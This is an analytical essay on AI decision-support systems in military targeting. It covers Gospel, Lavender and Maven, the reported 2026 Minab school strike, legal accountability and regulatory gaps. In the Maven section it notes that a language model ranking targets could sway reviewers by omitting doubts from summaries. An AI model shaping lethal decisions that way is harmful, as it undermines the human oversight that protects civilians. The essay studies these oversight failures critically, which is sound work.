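### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel to recommend targets, mainly buildings and equipment, and another called Lavender to list people. The Gospel searches surveillance data for patterns associated with enemy sites, and an analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said the targeting division produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 war, compared with 50 per year previously. NPR reported that the Gospel itself produced only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that war.

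An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America identified a gap in the Gospel's data. When analysts decided that intelligence did not show a target, they discarded it, so the system had examples of targets but lacked examples of things that only looked like targets. This makes it harder for the system to tell the two apart and leaves developers with little data for measuring the false-alarm rate. The institute's vice president hoped the military had since fixed the problem.

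Public knowledge of Lavender comes largely from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024. They said Lavender had at one point listed up to 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the military approved its wide use after finding a sample to be 90 per cent accurate. If the whole list was as accurate as the sample, about 3,700 of those men did not belong on it.

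One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". By the earlier odds calculation, such a reviewer does not change the list's accuracy.

Even when the name was correct, a strike could kill many civilians. An Israeli officer told +972 that a program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked suspected militants until they returned home, where the military bombed them. A senior military source told The Guardian that another algorithm estimated how many civilians remained in a building and displayed the result as green, yellow or red. An officer reviewing one program's output might therefore have relied on another program's estimate of the civilian harm.

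The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, rather than a list of people soldiers may attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and any further restrictions.

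Later reporting shifted attention from the analysts to their commanders. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 article by Dwoskin, write that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They say this in a footnote and don't examine the controversy further.

| Account | Basis | Oversight that would have failed | Records that could test it |
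|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approved targets in about 20 seconds each | Unnamed officer | Human-in-the-loop, because the review was a formality | Time per decision, and the share of targets rejected |
| Use of Lavender reflected confidence levels that commanders accepted | Later reporting, cited by researchers | Human-in-command, if those levels were too low | Dated orders, thresholds and limits on civilian deaths |
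| Analysts had to verify each target independently | Official statement | Neither, if the rules were sound and analysts followed them | The evidence each analyst opened before approving |

The first two accounts are compatible. Officers told the reporters that identifying a target had once involved a discussion and a legal adviser's approval, but that the process sped up after 7 October 2023 under pressure for more targets. One officer who defended using Lavender for low-ranking militants said that in wartime "you're willing to take the margin of error". If commanders had accepted that margin and wanted more targets, analysts had little reason to spend longer on each name. Telling analysts to be more careful would not have changed the accepted margin of error or the demand for targets.

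### The pace of the Iran campaign

In the 2026 war, which the US military called Operation Epic Fury, officials published many more figures about speed. Brennan collects several, and Stanley's statement adds others.

| Published figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Targets struck by US forces | Press reports |
| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | Targets struck by US forces | Official |
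| From weeks to hours | Time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region | Official |
| From days to seconds | "Targeting timelines", with no stated start or end | Official |
| From 20–30 minutes to 2–3 seconds | Delivery of threat intelligence to aircraft cockpits | Official |

Just Security calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over the number of targets the military could process before Maven, and asks how much scrutiny each one could have received. The question is fair, but the total alone isn't enough to answer it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, yet 100 teams working in parallel that day would have had 2.4 hours for each target. Planners could also have reviewed many of the targets before the war, since sites such as bases don't move.

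The total might also make reviews look slower than they were. It leaves out recommendations that reviewers rejected, and if they considered four for every one they approved, the 100 teams would have had 36 minutes for each. An average could also include both a command bunker that analysts had studied for months and a missile launcher that someone spotted ten minutes earlier. To work out the review time, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed targets, when they did it and how many targets they rejected.

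The reduction "from days to seconds" is just as hard to interpret. The seconds may cover only finding and transmitting information, or they may also include someone's decision to attack. Stanley doesn't specify which in the statement and gives no error rate, but nonetheless concludes that "the question now is not whether it works" but how to extend the system to more than three million users. The number of strikes shows how heavily the military used the system but doesn't show how often its recommendations were right.

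Maven also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Brennan describes it as an additional "reasoning layer". Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, states that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven. These descriptions could all be true if Claude summarised or ranked information about targets that came from elsewhere. It could still influence a reviewer by leaving a doubt out of a summary or moving a target up the list.

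Faster warnings to aircrews are easier to defend. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time taken to warn them to two or three seconds. Nobody can review a warning properly in that time, so people presumably don't approve each one. But a false warning usually leads only to a needless manoeuvre, while a late one can kill the crew. Under the threshold rule, a commander should therefore accept many false warnings to aircrews but not many wrong entries on a target list.

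### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Early American reports gave lower totals, from at least 165 on The Public's Radio to at least 175 in Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*.

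Within two weeks, unnamed US officials said a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Public's Radio reported that the military then opened a formal investigation, with interviews of everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. President Trump had at first blamed Iran and later said he didn't know enough to assign blame, according to Common Dreams.

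Sources told CNN that the military had believed the site to be a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and that outdated intelligence was at least partly to blame. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. If the target record still treated the school as part of the base, the images suggest it was about ten years out of date.

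The Times reported that when targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It added that Iran's navy had historically not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may help explain why the record was out of date.

Three unnamed sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays their claim that this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, the platform met one of the most important interpretation requirements by warning users that data had expired, but the warnings had no effect because users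 could proceed without acting on them.

That would be mainly a failure of human-in-command, because someone with authority would have let users bypass the alert or set a schedule that left no time to act on it. A stricter design would hold back any target with an expired record until a named person had rechecked it. The extra work could be quite modest. If, hypothetically, 200 of a day's 1,000 targets had expired records and each recheck took half an hour, the rechecks would take 100 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 13 analysts. Much of this could be done before a war starts.

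It is less clear whether AI played any part. Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Officials told the Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Some months later, Just Security noted that nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Maven might have taken the site from an old database and ranked it, or planners might have chosen it without AI. The speed of the campaign might also have made rechecking seem too slow even if no AI model handled the record, but no published account establishes this.

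People can make the same mistake without such tools. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. In the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Whether data centers or targeted bombs, don’t let AI make our decisions*, a former employee of the US mapping agency blames the strike on an outdated database and recalls that lawyers, analysts and a chain of command were in place. But faster targeting makes old database errors more dangerous. If one record in 1,000 wrongly described a civilian building as military, a campaign of 100 strikes would have about a 90 per cent chance of hitting no such buildings, while a campaign of 13,000 would hit about 13.

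The official inquiry moved slowly. An official quoted by CNN said that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. At about the same time, more than 120 days after the attack, the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. A review of the intelligence would be the natural way to learn who created the record, who last checked it and which programs used it.

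### The September hearing and the debate since

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI, including decision-support systems. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The notice lists nobody from the Pentagon, so the hearing was better suited to discussing policy than to finding out what happened in Minab.

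Summers went further in October, arguing that Western armed forces cannot keep their current form of human oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must remain human. British targeting doctrine already separates two such judgments. A legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should, because even a lawful strike can divide a coalition or turn local people against it.

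The second judgment should probably stay with people, since it depends on politics and has no fixed rule. But keeping it with people would not have been enough in Minab, because both advisers would have started from a record that described a school as part of a naval base. Brennan argued in November that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. This addresses the reported problem more directly, provided that analysts also have the time and authority to put a target on hold while they check it.

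### Why field reports and experiments differ

The officers who described Lavender said people approved almost anything the machine proposed. In the Israeli experiment, however, military personnel were less willing to approve strikes based on information from an AI than from a human officer. Both can be true, because the experiment could not detect officers who approve nearly every target regardless of its source.

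Officers who talk to reporters about a targeting system are probably more troubled by it than their colleagues, and those who checked every name carefully have less to report. Their accounts could therefore make deference look more common than it is. Experiments could have the opposite bias, because participants know they are being observed.

Working conditions probably matter more. By the officers' account, their superiors had tested Lavender, approved it and then asked for more targets. Analysts who rejected a name were therefore questioning their superiors' decision and slowing down the unit. Participants in an experiment have no quota and can reject a recommendation without explaining it to a commander. Analysts also made dozens of these decisions a day, and the decline in checking during long sessions with a coding agent suggests they would have become less careful over time.

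If CNN's sources are right, people in the Minab case disregarded a machine's warning rather than deferring to it, as the crew of the Vincennes disregarded correct data. They reportedly did so to save time, which is different from distrusting the software. Training people to resist automation bias would not stop them from disregarding warnings to save time, and it might make them more likely to dismiss an alert.

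Armed forces could investigate this with their own records. They would compare how often reviewers approved targets nominated by software and by people under similar time pressure, then check a random sample of each against what was actually at the site. They would also have to keep the recommendations that reviewers rejected, the kind of material that the Gospel's analysts had thrown away.

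## Who answers for an error that an AI system shaped

The failures behind the Minab strike reportedly went back years. The law of armed conflict places its duties mainly on the people closest to an attack, but an incorrect record may originate in an office far removed from them.

### From the developer to the commander

The brigade's program labelled a clinic "military site, 80 per cent" because the building had been a barracks in 2016. Suppose that label reaches a targeting cell, the commander approves a strike, and a missile hits the clinic.

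The company that built the program knew from its tests that such labels were right only half the time in towns. It should have reported this, but it had little say over how the brigade used the program. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a new Pentagon policy that requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. An army has good reason to want these rules, but they leave the developer with little more than a duty to warn.

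Somebody then connected the program to the brigade's map. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) calls such people integrators and argues that research on AI errors tends to overlook them in favour of developers and users. The article concerns decisions to go to war, but the role is the same here. The integrator knew that the brigade had bought the program to route convoys, and chose to display the date the software last processed a record instead of the date someone last saw the building. The integrator's job was to tell the developer how the brigade would use the program, and to tell the brigade what the program couldn't do.

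The analyst saw the label, six lorries and a link to the survey. Professional standards required the analyst to look further, and five minutes would have been enough to find the year 2016 and the clinic's website, but the analyst had only 36 seconds per alert.

The chief of intelligence set that workload. The chief also knew the program's record in towns, and had noticed the targeting cell copying labels from the convoy map. Either fact was a reason to stop the copying or to mark the labels as unchecked.

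The legal adviser received a file in which three sources agreed. An adviser can't easily tell that one source copied another, but can ask when anyone last observed the building. The Cove proposes a short script for this moment, in which the adviser asks, among other things, whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, where the data came from, and what the commander would ask if given ten more seconds.

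The commander had decided which uses of the program to permit, and then approved the strike. The people who advised the commander each knew only some of the facts, but together they knew enough to save the clinic.

### What the law requires before an attack

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

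Feasibility depends heavily on time. If nobody was firing from the clinic, the brigade could have waited an hour for a drone, and its failure to check would be hard to defend. If a launcher in the yard had been about to fire, the law would have required much less checking.

It also matters who has to verify a target, and when. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and considers precautions at each stage. In the brigade's case, somebody decided that barracks were lawful targets, the program classified this building as a barracks, and the targeting cell found its coordinates. The classification was wrong before any officer opened the file. Checking only the coordinates would have made the missile strike more accurate, but it would not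 have revealed that the building was a clinic.

The treaty also requires an attacker to presume that a building normally used by civilians is not serving a military purpose if its use is unclear. A label that is right half the time in towns surely leaves doubt. But the rule helps only if someone realises that the building might be civilian, and the brigade's file described it as a barracks.

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had feared a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the judges found that he could honestly have believed the destruction necessary. But neglecting information within reach counts against a commander. Ignorance is therefore harder to excuse when a system keeps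 the date of every observation.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how responsibility for an error can weaken when several people and agencies contribute to a decision. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for having the wrong target. It also concluded that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. A commander who received a wrong label from a national agency's software could make a similar defence.

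Command responsibility fits such errors poorly. It makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates, and a program is not a subordinate. An analyst's honest mistake generally isn't a war crime (international courts differ on whether recklessness is enough), so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. But Article 87 of Additional Protocol I also requires commanders to prevent and suppress breaches of the protocol that aren't crimes, and routinely skipping feasible checks is a breach. The Cove suggests that units record the model, its confidence score and the checks made for every strike an AI system recommended, and review these records as a set. A commander who read them would know if analysts were skipping checks, and would then have to act.

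When an error is not a crime, the remaining remedies are mostly discipline and compensation. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges because investigators found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. A state can still owe reparation for an unlawful attack even if no individual has committed a crime.

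All of this assumes that someone can show the assessment was wrong. The ruins of a clinic are evidence of an error, but if the brigade had shelled the battalion before a predicted crossing, nobody could prove that the battalion would not have crossed. Müller and colleagues make the same point about advice on starting a war, where the error is far larger and just as hard to prove.

### Whether the software needs a weapons review

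Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. A program that labels buildings is not a weapon in the usual sense, but it is arguably a method of warfare, because turning data into target lists changes how an army fights. That reasoning could also cover maps and spreadsheets, which help armies choose targets too. A workable rule would be to review software whose output is meant to select or rank targets, and to exclude software that only counts lorries for a warning.

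Even that line would not have covered the clinic case, because the brigade bought its program for convoys. A review might not have stopped the program either. Reviewers ask whether the law would prohibit its use, and a program with lawful uses can pass even if it is wrong about half the buildings in a town.

The Cove, drawing on work by Klaudia Klonowska and Damian Copeland, asks whether a state must review decision-support software again when its supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model. If the supplier sends an update every month and a review takes six weeks, the reviewers will never catch up. The brigade could instead test each update on a fixed set of known buildings and request a full legal review only if the errors change materially or the program gains a new use.

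### Rules for weapons and rules for analysis

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the best-known national rule in this field. It requires the controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators and to give clear feedback on the system's status. People who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The brigade's analyst needed a clear display just as much, but software that only recommends isn't a weapon system, so these requirements don't cover it. A missile that used the same detector to select its own targets would face a demanding review by senior officials.

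The directive's 2023 text may have changed since this evidence was published. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. Gallego (2026), a US senator, had asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations" as well as by weapons.

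The memorandum is broader than the directive. It requires a governance policy for AI in all national security systems, which would include intelligence software. It also makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but in a clause about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy. That clause does not cover a foreign civilian harmed by a wrong assessment, although the memorandum elsewhere requires AI systems to operate lawfully.

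| Rule | Status | Does it reach the program that flagged the clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Binding within the Pentagon | No, unless the program is part of a weapon system |
| US intelligence directives 203 and 505 | Binding on US intelligence agencies | Yes in an agency, but they don't govern a targeting cell's decision to strike |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes, including training against automation bias |
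| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, with a military exclusion | No, if its use is exclusively military |
| Australia's defence AI policy, March 2026 | Binding within Australian Defence | Yes, but without a standard for judging a commander |
| US Senate committee's defence bill, June 2026 | Draft | Partly, where the program supports the use of force |

The Political Declaration comes closest to addressing the brigade's problem. It covers decision support as well as weapons. Under its training provision, states should make sure that people who use or approve military AI understand the system's limits well enough to judge its output in context and resist automation bias. But the Declaration is voluntary and sets no error rate or minimum time for a check, so an army could meet the training provision with a one-hour course and then give its analysts 36 seconds per alert.

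Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and that the design helps them stay aware of automation bias. But Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army lent the police a system for detecting buildings, the Act could apply to the police but still not to the army.

Australia's policy requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls, and commits the country to Article 36 reviews. According to The Cove, Australian officers have no operational standard of their own, so when they work with allies they follow whichever standard the ally has built into its tool. The article gives the hypothetical case of an officer who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike and must spend some of them asking, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

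In the United States, Congress has so far legislated mainly about weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises an enacted provision on legal reviews before the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's draft for the following year goes further and would require, according to the Arms Control Association, records of the data and logic behind target selection and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An analyst who caught the clinic error in time could report it to that repository. The draft gives an important role to the Pentagon's testing office, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

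Several groups want to close the gap between weapons and analysis, but in different ways. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat software that runs the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* urges regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons to the legal risks of decision support. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, from the campaign group Article 36, calls on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until they have agreed on international rules.

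The CSIS proposal would cover the targeting cell's own software, but probably not a convoy map made elsewhere. A rule based on how the output is used would work better. It would require anyone who moved a label from a map to a target list to verify it first, whatever the software's original purpose.

### Whether approval secures responsibility or shifts blame

Almost every policy on military AI keeps a person in charge of the use of force. Supporters of mandatory approval want a named person to sign off on each decision, so that investigators know whom to question and the person who signs has a reason to be careful. Critics reply that this can put the blame on someone who had no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The officer who approved the strike on the clinic would take the blame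 for an old survey, a badly chosen date field and a workload that other people had set.

Supporters of human approval argue persuasively that abolishing it would not shift the blame to whoever set the workload. It would remove the last person who could have stopped the strike, and everyone else could still claim to have contributed only a part. The Cove ends with the reminder "You can say no," and an officer who has no time to check can refuse to approve the strike.

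It is harder for an officer to refuse approval a hundred times a day than once. If superiors want 1,000 decisions an hour, the officer has 3.6 seconds for each. An officer who rejects everything that can't be verified in that time will reject nearly all of it and won't keep the post for long. Andersin (2025), writing about facial recognition in Gaza, wants commanders to understand these systems better and to take enough time to verify targets. The approving officer can learn more about the systems but usually has no way to get more time.

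An investigation could test whether the fault lay with the officer who approved the strike or with whoever designed the conditions the officer worked under. It would give the same file, with the same display and time limit, to 20 officers of similar training, mixed in with other files so that they didn't know where the error was. If 16 of them caught it, the officer who approved the strike was probably careless. If only three did, most competent people would have missed it under those conditions, and whoever designed them should answer for the error. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, in which fewer than one tester in seven blocked the danger, suggests that the second result would be common. People who approve a decision are therefore responsible only for errors they had a fair chance of finding.

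### When every target is lawful

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, describe a danger that would remain even if every output were correct and properly reviewed. As Shereshevsky summarises their argument, the law of armed conflict forbids some attacks and permits others, but never obliges an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find enough targets. He imagines a traditional staff that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or over 18,000 a year. With that many targets available, a shortage of them would no longer limit destruction.

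The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but officers normally apply it to one attack at a time. A strike expected to kill two civilians may pass, and so may each of 5,000 such strikes, which together would be expected to kill 10,000.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. He also leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without the software, or would strike as widely as their staffs could manage. Existing law offers some help. When a commander can choose between several targets that would bring a similar advantage, the protocol requires choosing the one that endangers civilians least, and a longer list gives the commander more options. But this rule doesn't help when an army intends to hit everything on the list.

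One proposed remedy is to tighten the proportionality requirement for strikes that use decision-support software. The law could presume such a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or permit these strikes only against high-value targets.

A hypothetical example shows what these rules would do. Suppose software finds 1,000 lawful targets in a month. An attack would kill one civilian at each of 700 targets, four at each of 250, and 20 at each of the other 50. A staff without software finds 100 targets in the same proportions. Sixty of the 1,000 are high-value targets, with 30 in the 20-death group, 20 in the four-death group and ten in the one-death group.

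| Method and rule | Strikes | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Staff without software, current law | 100 | 270 |
| Software, current law | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Software, no strike expected to kill more than ten | 950 | 1,700 |
| Software, high-value targets only | 60 | 690 |

The threshold prevents 1,000 deaths but still leaves more than six times as many as the staff would have caused without software, because it limits the deaths per strike but not the number of strikes. Restricting strikes to high-value targets does limit their number, but it still permits more than twice as many deaths as the slower staff would cause, since valuable targets are often in dangerous places.

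An army would also have a reason to evade the restriction by crediting its software's targets to human analysts. It could make only 60 strikes if it admitted using the software, but all 1,000 if it hid the fact. Outsiders would struggle to disprove its claim because software is used in every part of intelligence work. Shereshevsky also warns that states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and that a defender might place more of its forces among civilians to push strikes over the threshold.

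Applying the stricter rules to every strike, however the army found the target, would remove the reason to hide the use of software. To address scale directly, a government could also cap the total civilian harm it will accept in a month of operations. The cap would depend on honest casualty estimates, and officers might come to treat it as an allowance to use up. But an army with a cap would at least have to decide how much lawful destruction it wanted before the software identified more targets.
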